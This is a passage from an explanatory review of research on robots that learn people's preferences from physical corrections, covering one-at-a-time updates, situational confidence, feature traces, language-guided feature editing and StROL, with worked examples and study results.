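Losey and colleagues also measured how much their shortcuts reduced performance. They simulated a cup moving in a plane and compared the fast method with a slower one that tracked a full probability distribution over the weights. They scored each method by its regret, the reward lost compared with a robot given the true weights from the start. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one.

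That loss is small, but the test was mild. To make the slower method workable, the researchers allowed the single unknown weight only two values, 0 and 1, which left little uncertainty to lose. The slower method also planned as if the true weights were about to become known, so the comparison does not measure what a robot loses by never trying to learn them.

### When one push changes two features

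People rarely change just one thing when they push an arm with seven joints. In the invented example below, a robot starts with a weight of 0 on staying low and 0.5 on staying clear of the person, and α is 1. The person wants the cup lower, so she pushes the arm down three times. Each push also draws the arm slightly towards her, so it changes the features by +0.4 for staying low and −0.1 for staying clear.

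| | Weight on staying low | Weight on staying clear |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pushes | 0 | 0.5 |
| After three pushes, updating everything | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| After three pushes, updating only the most-changed feature | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Losey and colleagues call the rule that updates every weight "all-at-once learning." In the example, this rule cuts the clearance weight by more than half, although the person never asked the robot to come closer. After six such pushes, the weight would be −0.1, and the robot would get a higher score the closer it came to her.

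To prevent this, they assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, and they update only that feature's weight. They call this one-at-a-time learning. In principle, the robot would calculate how changing each weight would alter its best path, then pick the weight whose effect looks most like the push. That takes too long during a movement, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot can then simply pick the feature that the push changed most. The person can still correct several features during a task, as long as she does so at different moments.

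Now suppose the robot has to choose among three paths and path length does not matter.

| Path | Staying low | Staying clear | Reward before | Reward after all-at-once | Reward after one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and wide | 0.2 | 0.9 | **0.45** | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Low and wide | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.86 | **1.07** |
| Lowest and close | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | **0.98** | 1.01 |

The robot starts on the high, wide path. After one-at-a-time learning, it takes the low, wide path, which is roughly what the person wanted. After all-at-once learning, it carries the cup right past her.

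One-at-a-time learning keeps these pushes from changing the clearance weight, but it does not guarantee clearance. A robot's choice of path depends on how its weights compare with each other, so raising one reduces the influence of the others. After a fourth identical push, the weight on staying low would be 1.6 while the clearance weight would still be 0.5, and the one-at-a-time robot would also choose the close path, by 1.33 to 1.31. The person may stop pushing before then because the cup is low enough, but only a hard limit on distance rules out the close path.

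One-at-a-time learning can also pick the wrong feature. Suppose the woman wants more room and pushes the arm away, but her hand comes down from above, so the arm drops as well. The push changes the feature for staying low by +0.3 and the feature for staying clear by +0.2. Starting again from weights of 0 for staying low and 0.5 for staying clear, one-at-a-time learning attributes the push to height. It raises the height weight to 0.3 and leaves the clearance weight at 0.5. The low, wide path now scores 0.53 and the high, wide path 0.51, so the robot switches to the path that passes closer to her. All-at-once learning would have raised the clearance weight to 0.7 and kept the robot on the wider path. If the woman always pushes from above, repeating the push will not help, but a few spoken words might.

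Which feature changed "most" also depends on how engineers scale the features. They might scale height from 0 to 1 over half a metre, and distance from the person from 0 to 1 over three metres. Lowering the cup by 10 centimetres would then count as a change of 0.2, while moving it 30 centimetres further away would count as only 0.1. Losey and colleagues adjusted their features to be equally sensitive, and a home robot with dozens of features would need the same adjustment.

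They compared the two rules in a simulation with three features: path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and did not care how close it came to her. When her corrections were perfect, both rules worked equally well. When her corrections were noisier, she tended to pull the cup towards her body while lowering it. She then had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. Much of the extra correction went into undoing what the robot had wrongly learned about distance at the start. The result supports one-at-a-time learning when a push has a small side effect and a larger intended one. The simulation did not include pushes whose side effect was larger than the intended change, which would cause the one-at-a-time rule to learn about the wrong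 feature.

### Trying it with people

For the first user study, Losey and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 34 from the University of California, Berkeley. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used the robot before. It was a JACO2 arm with seven joints, which carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. The participants corrected the arm by hand in two conditions, one in which it learned from their pushes and one in which it had only impedance control, and they had two attempts at each task.

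The learning robot needed significantly less force and contact time from the person, and it came closer to the desired path. Participants then rated both versions from 1 to 7, with higher scores being better.

| | Impedance control only | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
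| Response not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the first three rows are large and statistically significant, but the design of the comparison made them likely. The questions about understanding included whether the robot had learned from corrections, and the version with only impedance control could not learn. The study provides stronger evidence that people can use the method and find it less tiring than holding an arm in place.

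The last two rows matter more for safety. Learning did not make the robot significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode". A robot that replans its whole path can respond to a small push with a large change, and someone sitting beside the arm needs to know where it will go next. On their second attempt, people got slightly better at handling the impedance-controlled arm but not the learning arm, which may mean the learning arm is harder to get used to.

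The first study could not compare the two update rules, because the robot had only one weight to learn in each task. The second study had 12 participants aged 18 to 30, all but one with a technical background. Its robot had three features to weigh: the length of the path, the distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In the easier task, the robot held the cup at the correct angle but too far above the table. In the harder one, both the height and the angle were wrong. Before each task, the researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how that rule worked.

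When both features were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights closer to the correct ones and did better on both height and angle. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the right distance from the table. Perhaps a push meant to lower the arm sometimes tilted the cup more than it lowered it, and at those moments the robot learned nothing about height. Losey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which rule is better for simple corrections.

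In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they used no less force or time correcting it, and they did not feel more successful at teaching it. The paths the arm travelled did not differ significantly overall either. Learning people's preferences more accurately did not make their work easier within a single short task. It could be more valuable if the robot kept its weights for the next day, but neither study tested this.

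### An objective that someone else chose

In these studies, the researchers chose the correct objective for each task rather than having participants teach the robot their own preferences. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get from one to the other with as little interaction as possible. The researchers set the objective themselves because they had no access to people's private preferences and needed a known correct answer to measure the robot's performance against.

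The studies therefore show how well people can pass on an objective they have just seen, but not how well the robot discovers what someone wants. A participant who had watched the desired path knew exactly when to stop pushing. The woman in the armchair hasn't been shown a path. She may know only that the cup feels too close, and she may push too far and then change her mind. The researchers also chose features that were easy to understand and, in the second study, told participants which ones the robot's model included. They acknowledge that real objectives will involve more features, some of them less intuitive.

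None of the tasks showed whether a lesson learned with one object or in one room should apply to another. Robohub's account of the first study lists how and when to generalise to new tasks as one of the open questions. For example, a robot that has learned to carry a full mug low over a table should not necessarily carry a bread knife the same way when a child is sitting there.

### Later methods

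*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that each push is independent of the others. In one example, a robot carries a bag of groceries between two arms, and a person can push only one arm at a time. When she moves one arm away from an obstacle, she brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag. A robot that interprets this push in isolation learns that she wants the bag squeezed. Her next push, which moves the second arm, shows that she does not.

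Li and colleagues' robot scores the whole sequence of corrections. For each possible objective, it adds up the rewards of the paths that the corrections produced, giving more weight to later paths, and subtracts the person's total effort. It then compares this score with the best score anyone with that objective could have achieved in the same number of corrections. Working out the best scores is slow, so the robot does it in advance for a range of objectives. In tests with people, this worked better than treating the pushes separately or looking only at the final path. The robot also keeps side effects, which one-at-a-time learning discards immediately, and uses later pushes to judge whether the person meant them. Until a later push comes, it may still draw the wrong conclusion from the first.

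Other researchers kept the update but questioned the fixed list of features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that meets a push that its existing features cannot account for first learns a new feature from the person, then uses the original push to update the weights. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot learns rewards without predefined features. Wang replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function and uses the timing of the intervention.

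Some of the newest systems use corrections to train the robot's policy directly, with no list of weights for the person to adjust. In *PAKT* (2026), an operator holds down a button to pause the robot and guides its arm by hand, and the system adds the recorded movement to its training data. The system rewards the robot only when a trained classifier judges the task a success. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) adds small learned adjustments to an existing policy. People's corrections determine when the robot may try an adjustment and which combinations of joint movements it may use, but the task reward determines which adjustments it keeps. If that reward measured only whether the cup arrived, a path that gave the person plenty of room would score the same as one that passed close to her face.

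Policies trained this way can handle skills that are hard to describe with a few features, but unintended learning becomes harder to spot. In the example with the three pushes, an engineer who checked the all-at-once robot could see that its clearance weight had dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 and restore it. A neural network policy is spread over many parameters and has no single clearance weight to check, so someone would have to test how close the arm now comes to people.

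## When the robot has no concept for what the person wants

To study misspecification, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table. They were to keep the cup away from their bodies so that it could not spill on their clothes. The robot had three features: the effort of the movement, the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. No weighting of those features could represent "keep away from me", so what the participants wanted lay outside the robot's hypothesis space.

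The participants guided the arm the whole way, so they gave full demonstrations rather than pushes. Bobu and colleagues apply the same idea to both, but the idea is easier to understand with a complete path.

### Why tracking uncertainty does not help

A robot can become almost certain of one objective even when every objective it considers is wrong. In the invented example below, a person guides the cup around her body, and the robot compares three objectives that it initially rated equally likely.

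| Objective | Probability of her path under this objective | Robot's belief after one path | Robot's belief after three such paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save effort | 0.00001 | 20% | 3% |
| Stay low | 0.00001 | 20% | 3% |
| Avoid the laptop | 0.00003 | 60% | 93% |

Her path would be very unlikely under any of the three hypotheses. But Bayes' rule divides each probability by their total so that the beliefs add up to 100 per cent, which hides how small the probabilities were. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 would have given the same beliefs. After three such paths, the robot is 93 per cent sure that she is protecting the laptop.

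### Situational confidence

Bobu and colleagues keep the lost information by having the robot estimate β, the number for how reliably a person picks the best option, together with the weights. Engineers usually fix β in advance. For a path ξ, the formula of Jeon and colleagues becomes:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β·θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·θ·Φ(ξ′))

The sum runs over a sample of 1,500 other paths the arm could have taken. A path that scores badly under every set of weights is almost impossible at a high β, so it fits best with a β near zero. At that β, the path is equally likely under every set of weights, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

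The robot's situational confidence, β, measures how well the best available objective explains what the person did. The weights must keep a fixed overall size for this to work, because doubling them all and halving β would give exactly the same predictions.

The robot in the experiment compared 19 combinations of weights at nine levels of β, from 0.01 to 100. When participants had to avoid the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led it to the right weights with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which it had no feature for, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest levels of β.

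This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate for pushes. The robot works out how the push u would change the features it knows about. It then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount, and compares the two:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions a push can have, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Someone who only wants to change features the robot already has should push barely harder than necessary, so the difference between her effort and the effort needed is small and β̂ is large. If she pushes much harder, the extra effort is probably meant to change something the robot has no feature for.

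In the invented example below, the robot knows only about height above the table, k is 2 and λ is 1.

| Push | Force down | Force sideways | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the table | 8 | 1 | 65 | 64 | 1 |
| Away from her body | 2 | 8 | 68 | 4 | 0.016 |

The two pushes are almost equally strong. Lowering the cup required nearly all of the first push. With the second, the woman was moving the cup away from herself, and it dipped a little on the way. An ordinary learner would still conclude from the second push that she wants the cup lower.

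The robot turns β̂ into a number p between 0 and 1 and multiplies the usual update by it:

θ ← θ + α·p·(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)), with p = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ is the probability that the robot's features explain the push, given β̂, multiplied by how likely the feature changes would be if the person were pursuing the objective θ. Γ₀ is the probability that the features do not explain the push, multiplied by how likely the changes would be as random scatter around the robot's plan. If the robot is certain that its features explain the push, p is 1 and it makes the full update, and if it is certain that they don't, p is 0 and the weights don't change. For a feature change of 0.2 and an α of 1, the weight would move by 0.18 if p were 0.9, but by only 0.01 if p were 0.05.

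The engineers must also decide how widely the random scatter spreads. If the spread is much too wide or much too narrow, Γ₀ vanishes, p goes to 1 and the robot learns from everything again. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this setting with recorded pushes and had no way to automate it. A badly calibrated robot would lose its protection without any visible sign.

### Tests with real pushes

The recordings came from 12 more people, who each intervened once while the arm followed a set path without learning. The researchers asked them to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about some of these features but not others. The same push could therefore be explainable in one calculation but not in another.

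On average, β̂ was higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017, a difference that chance would rarely produce). Unexplainable pushes had values close to zero. Values for explainable pushes varied widely because some people pushed more accurately than others. A clumsy push about a known feature can therefore look like a push about an unknown one. The recordings also showed that even unexplainable pushes noticeably changed the known features, so an ordinary learner would have updated its weights each time.

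In the main user study, 12 people aged 18 to 30 corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person corrected both a robot that estimated β and one that always made the full update, without knowing how either worked.

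When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the best one on the features the researchers measured (p = 0.001). The weights also fluctuated less. In one example, a person tried to straighten a tilted cup, and the robot with the fixed β kept changing the weight on its table feature, which made the arm's path oscillate. When the robot had the feature, estimating β caused no measurable loss.

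Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that this robot understood them better or completed the task better. This is to be expected, because avoiding unintended learning does not teach the robot what the person wants, and she still has to straighten the tilted cup herself.

The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push. A woman with a tremor or a stiff shoulder may push inefficiently even when she wants something simple, such as having the cup held lower. Her β̂ would be low, and the robot would barely update from her push. A robot calibrated on young, healthy people could therefore learn little from the people it was bought to help, so engineers would need to recalibrate it for each user.

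### Confident about the wrong feature

The most serious failure occurred when Bobu and colleagues repeated the demonstrations from a different starting position. They again asked participants to keep the cup away from the body, but this time some participants took a route that also kept it well away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these participants wanted to protect the laptop.

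A high β therefore shows that the robot's features can explain what the person did, but not that the person acted because of them. Distance from the body and distance from the laptop were correlated, and the robot had a feature only for the laptop. In such a case, estimating β gives no protection, because the wrong explanation also fits the person's behavior.

Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot's conclusion is reasonable, since avoiding the laptop also keeps the cup away from the woman. This holds only while the laptop stays where it is, so her corrections would appear to have worked until she moved it. If she moves it to the other side of the table, the robot may carry the coffee closer to her to avoid the laptop. If she puts it in a drawer, nothing in the robot's objective keeps the cup away from her.

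Other participants in the same test took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop. The robot had low confidence in every explanation of those demonstrations, and its confidence stayed low when it combined the demonstrations from all 12 participants. The variety among 12 people exposed the mistake, but a home robot gets most of its corrections from one or two people. They tend to sit in the same chairs with their belongings in the same places, so more corrections from them would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

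A robot can also make the opposite error and fail to recognize what a person wants even though it has the right feature. Participants who had to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, as people normally do. The robot's feature added up the height at every point of the path, so the ideal path under that feature dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. A single natural demonstration was so far from this path that the robot could not clearly identify what the person wanted, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to do so.

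### When the ignored push was a warning

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot's confidence is low, it could stop and ask what the person meant if the two are handling an object together. If the robot is assisting someone at close quarters, they say it may be appropriate to dismiss the correction and carry on with the task.

Ignoring a push makes sense if someone brushed against the arm, but it is dangerous if the woman in the armchair is pushing hot tea away from her face. A robot with no feature for her face would have trouble explaining that push, so it would leave its weights unchanged. When she let go, the arm would return to its planned path towards her face, and it would repeat that approach at every delivery. A robot that learned the wrong thing from the push would at least change its route, perhaps for the better.

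The robot has to decide both whether to change its weights and what to do with its arm in the meantime. Low confidence is a good reason to leave the weights alone, but not to keep moving. Wang argues that the timing of an intervention is itself evidence that the robot's behaviour just before was unwanted. The robot can use this evidence even if it cannot interpret the direction of the push. It could stop, move the cup back the way it came and ask. Some of these stops would be unnecessary and tiresome, but they would delay the task by only a few seconds, while missing a warning could cause a scald.

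A hard limit on how close the robot can come to her face would protect her whether or not the robot interpreted the push correctly, but only if engineers had thought to include it and the robot could detect her face. The robot should also record the push so that it can learn from it later if someone supplies the missing feature.

### Teaching a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, when the robot's confidence estimate, β̂, falls below a threshold, the robot stops trying to interpret the push and asks the person for "feature traces." To give one, she moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the cup above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the gap. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

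Each trace contains a lot of information because the feature should fall steadily along it. Every earlier position should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in one of the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network φ learns to score positions so that they match these comparisons:

P(s scores higher than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

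The network also learns to give all the traces about the same high value at the start and about the same low value at the end. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight from the original push.

The researchers taught a real arm six features, including distance from a person, with more room needed in front than at the side. With ten traces, the learned version of this feature closely resembled the intended one. In a later study, held remotely because of the pandemic, 12 people taught this feature and two others by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were far better than chance and not significantly worse than experts' features. Objectives built on them also worked better in new situations than objectives a neural network learned from experts' full demonstrations.

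These participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone at home must first work out what is bothering her. If it is something like comfort, she may not know where a trace should begin. It is also harder to show a robot how much to slow down near an object than how far away to stay.

Teaching the robot about distance from the body is itself risky, because each trace starts with the arm where the person does not want it. She should at least use an empty cup and have the arm move only under her hand. The method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also lets people teach features one at a time before the robot learns the task, so a family could teach the important ones before the robot carries hot tea.

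New features can suffer from the same correlations as old ones. When a person drags an arm away from a laptop, she also drags it away from everything next to the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach several models to avoid only the laptop. Every model learned to avoid the area around both objects when taught with traces made by moving the robot.

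Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's movement the same and move the objects instead. The robot replays its path while the person shifts the laptop until the path is acceptable. Only the laptop has moved, so its position must be what made the difference. With these traces, one model learned a feature close to the intended one, but two others avoided too wide an area and the original feature-trace method failed. In principle, the woman could separate the effect of her body's position from that of the laptop's in the same way, by moving her chair back until the path no longer bothered her. Ngui and colleagues work in extended reality, where people can rearrange virtual objects and put a virtual arm in bad positions without risk. They made all the traces themselves, so it is not yet known whether other people would find the method natural.

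### Features proposed by language and vision models

Giving ten traces is a lot of work for someone who could say "don't spill coffee on my laptop". In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model uses such remarks to edit the robot's list of features. It first judges whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to calculate it. It can then widen a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features it considers irrelevant. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

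All three kinds of edit were useful. In seven simulated navigation problems, the full system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Over a series of five corrections, the other methods got worse as unnecessary features accumulated. Twelve people who typed corrections rated the full system better than the add-only method at understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended consequences. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically.

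The language model's common sense helps with widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but the researchers found that it fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A woman who is blind in her left eye may want every object to approach from the right, and a model that relies on what most people want could misinterpret her. The system also ignores amounts, so "stay even further away from the laptop" adds no information if the system already has a feature for the laptop.

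Removing features carries a particular risk at home. After a remark about the laptop, the model might classify distance from the person as irrelevant and delete it. This is another reason to keep minimum distances outside the objective, so that edits to the objective can't change them.

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but doesn't know how its meaning changes with context. Thirty centimetres from a stove is plenty when the stove is cold but may be too little when it is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) teaches the robot these effects by showing people two situations and asking in which one the robot respects a single feature better. The feature might be distance from a laptop, for example, with the robot carrying a full or an empty cup. In one simulated task, the robot carried utensils and was supposed to keep sharper ones further from the person. In simulation,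 this approach took a tenth as many questions as methods that learned the effects of context implicitly. Twelve people managed to teach the robot their own preferences this way, and those preferences differed.

Vision-language models, which handle images and text, can propose an explanation for a correction and check it. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes control of a robot that is about to fail, corrects it and describes the problem in words. The model then writes a rule with a condition and a penalty, for example that the robot should avoid tilting the mug while placing it. The system tests the rule against all the recorded corrections of that type. The rule has to trigger before the person stepped in, and the penalty has to be higher just before that moment than during the correction. If the rule fails either test, the model revises it.

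With three to six corrections per task, a real robot arm completed an average of 61 per cent of its task stages, compared with 35 per cent for the next best method. In another test, the system learned from a single correction to keep clear of the steam handle on a coffee machine, and it avoided hitting it in all ten new scenes. But its rules do not represent contact forces, so it could not learn that someone wants a gentler grip.

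The tests reject explanations that contradict the recordings, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. If the laptop was beside the person in every recording, "avoid the laptop" would pass both tests, and only the person's own words could rule it out. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can pass without matching what the person meant. If the model runs out of attempts, the system keeps its last rule even though that rule has failed. A home robot should ask the person instead.

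How a robot asks for more demonstrations affects how well it learns from them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people give a real arm further demonstrations after a first set had taught it too little about distance from a person or a laptop. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved its objective slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked without explanation, or first showed people the mistake it would make, the objective got slightly worse. But the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, and it could choose only from features it already had. A robot with no feature for the woman's body could not have asked about it, and might have asked her about the laptop instead.

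## Noisy, biased and contradictory corrections

A robot can have a feature for everything a person cares about and still fail to learn what she wants. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes an arm that carries a cup past a pitcher of water. The person wants more room between them, but she pushes too hard and the robot learns too much from the push. Her next correction overshoots as well, and the robot swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it without settling.

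Mehta and colleagues borrow methods from control engineering, which deals with the same problem in thermostats that overheat a room and then overcool it. They treat the robot's weights θ as a state that changes over time, and each correction as an input that changes it. The weights should settle at θ*, the values that express what the person really wants.

### When the weights settle

A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Engineers can prove this without calculating its whole path by finding a quantity, such as the marble's energy, that is zero at the bottom, positive everywhere else and always falling. They call this quantity a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

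For a robot that learns, Mehta and colleagues use the squared distance between the robot's weights and the true ones, V = ‖e‖², where e = θ* − θ. The robot updates its weights by αg, where g is the change that its learning rule derives from the push and α is the learning rate. V falls whenever

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0, or equivalently α < 2(e·g) / ‖g‖²

The update must therefore point at least partly towards the true weights and not be too long. With a single weight, it has to go in the right direction and cover less than twice the remaining error. Suppose the weight is 0.6 and the person wants 1.0. A push that raises the weight by 0.7 overshoots to 1.3 but still reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.3. A push that raises it by 1.0 increases the error to 0.6.

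The room for mistakes shrinks as the robot learns. Once the weight has reached 0.95, any change of more than 0.1 makes it worse, so a clumsy push that helped on the first day can do harm a month later. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) proves a related result for a system that tunes itself to a person's preferences in real time. The limit on how far the system can stray from equilibrium shrinks over time but never reaches zero, because part of it is a constant that is larger for larger step sizes.

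A robot can also satisfy the condition and become more dangerous, because V adds up the squared errors in all the weights. Suppose the weight on staying low is 1.0 too small and the weight on staying clear of the person is exactly right. An update that halves the first error but lowers the clearance weight by 0.4 cuts V from 1.00 to 0.41, yet the robot may now carry the cup closer to her face. The robot can also satisfy the condition while learning a preference that is itself unsafe, so a stable learner needs hard limits as much as an unstable one.

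### How StROL changes the learning rule

StROL stands for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning. It keeps the robot's original rule g and adds a correction term ĝ:

θ ← θ + α(g + ĝ)

A small neural network produces ĝ. The robot cannot check the stability condition while someone is pushing it, because the condition contains θ*, which it does not know. The network therefore trains beforehand on imaginary people:

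1. The computer draws a set of true weights from a prior, which describes how likely different preferences are.
2. It draws a position for the robot and a current estimate of the weights.
3. It calculates the push that would best move the estimate towards the true weights.
4. It adds random noise to the push and, if the designers wish, a constant bias.
5. It adjusts the network so that the left side of the stability condition becomes as negative as possible across all these cases.

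In one example, the robot has to learn whether to carry a cup straight over a laptop or around it. Under the original rule, two almost identical pushes could teach it opposite choices. After training, a whole region of pushes taught it to go around, and pushes in the opposite region taught it to go straight.

The network's output cannot be larger than the original update, so it can double an update or cancel it, but not reverse it. Mehta and colleagues added this bound because an unrestricted network could make the robot learn one of the preferences its designers thought likely, whatever the person did. Losey's (2025) review of his group's work, *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, describes narrowing the range of outcomes as an aim, since designers know in advance that a robot should not learn to hit obstacles.

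Narrowing is useful against collisions but risky for personal preferences. If the designers expect people to want the robot to stay either 0.6 or 1.2 metres away, the network could cancel the pushes of a woman who wants two metres because a robot once knocked her over. Mehta and colleagues recommend giving ĝ less influence when the prior or the model of the person is unreliable. A home robot's prior should also include people who want unusually large distances.

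### Tests in simulation and with people

In one simulation, 100 virtual people each corrected a robot arm over five timesteps. Most wanted the arm either to reach a plate and avoid a cup or to do the reverse. *StROL RAL*, a code repository from the research group VT-Collab, lists the average regret (lost reward) for each learning rule. Noise and bias are percentages of the largest possible push.

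| Simulated people | Ordinary update | One feature at a time | Ignoring unexplained pushes | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (25% noise) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| No noise or bias | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50% noise, 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Preferences outside the expected pattern | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

StROL did best in every row, but the differences in the last row were not statistically significant. Much of its advantage came from information about which preferences were likely, which the other rules lacked. In a simulation of 250 drivers, the advantage also disappeared when the drivers' actions became much noisier and more biased than in training. A version that learned its whole rule from scratch, without g, had a regret of more than 3 in the first three rows, so StROL still needed the engineers' original rule.

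Designers can improve a robot's learning if they know how people err, even if they don't know what people want. In another simulation, VT-Collab gave StROL no information about likely preferences but trained it with people who had a constant bias. StROL had lower regret than the other rules. A manufacturer could measure such biases in older users before selling a robot.

In the user study, 12 participants with an average age of 23.5 taught a robot arm three tasks by pushing it. The arm carried a cup across a table that held a plate and a pitcher. The training had covered the preferences behind two of the tasks but not the third, which was to keep away from everything.

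| Average over all tasks | One feature at a time | Ignoring unexplained pushes | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
| Seconds spent correcting | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.38 |

Both differences were significant, and participants found StROL more intuitive to teach. With the other rules, some participants gave up after a few corrections and left the robot doing the task badly. These results are good evidence that people can teach a robot faster when its learning rule accounts for their mistakes.

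The study does not show that learning stays stable in a home. As in earlier studies, the robot first showed participants the ideal path to copy. It also retained nothing between trials, and Mehta and colleagues define their problem as a single interaction with one person whose preference is fixed. Losey's review extends the approach from weights to the robot's physical state, so that a robot in an unfamiliar situation tends to move back towards situations its teacher has shown it. Neither version covers months of corrections from a family.

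### Reading several corrections together

Some pushes look like mistakes only when the robot considers each one alone. In Li and colleagues' grocery-bag task, redirecting the bag means briefly squeezing or stretching it. Nine people taught the robot in five episodes each. The robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates, so guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. It picked correctly 82 per cent of the time when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, 53 per cent when it considered only the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated each push separately.

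More pushes did not help the robot that treated each push separately. It sometimes favoured the right objective at first, then abandoned it as the pushes continued, because each one had the same kind of side effect. In a second study, 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. The final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections when people steered one robot, because they could fix nearly everything, but it was much less informative when they steered two.

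The method assumes that one person with one aim made all the pushes. If a husband and wife take turns pushing the robot, it will look for a single objective that explains both sets of pushes.

### How far to move after each correction

A robot that adjusts its distance only a little after each correction is less sensitive to clumsy pushes, but slower to respond when someone has good reason to want more room. In the invented example below, a robot stops 0.6 metres from a woman who wants it to stop 1.2 metres away. After each correction, it closes a fixed share of the gap between its current distance and the distance she indicates. In the middle column, she indicates exactly 1.2 metres each time. In the last column, she misses by about 20 centimetres at random, and the figures show the typical error that remains however long the robot learns.

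| Share of the gap closed | Corrections until within 8 cm | Lasting error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 12 cm |
| 25% | 8 | 8 cm |
| 10% | 20 | 5 cm |

People shouldn't have to tell a robot 20 times to keep back. Learning in small steps can also make them think the robot has learned nothing. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) point out in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that a robot may update continuously while its teacher notices only once the change is large enough to see. A teacher who sees no change may push harder or give up, and either response would mislead the robot further.

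The Kalman filter of Losey and O'Malley, which moves uncertain weights further than settled ones, avoids having to fix one step size. For a single setting such as distance, if each correction shows the wanted value with some error, the filter closes this share of the gap:

K = (P + M) / (P + M + N)

P is the robot's current uncertainty, M is how much the preference may shift between corrections, and N is how noisy the corrections are. If P starts at 1, N is 1 and M is zero, the first correction closes half the gap, the second a third and the tenth an eleventh. If M is 0.1, the share levels off at about 27 per cent, so the robot keeps adjusting to new corrections. Engineers have to choose M and N, so they must decide in advance how often they expect people to change their minds.

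Uncertainty lets the robot plan cautiously when nobody is correcting it, but can also lead it to take more risks while it learns. Losey and O'Malley's robot can choose starting positions where a correction would be most informative, which brings it close to whatever it is unsure about. The robot learned fastest with this strategy in simulation, but a robot should not use it to learn how close to a person it can carry hot tea.

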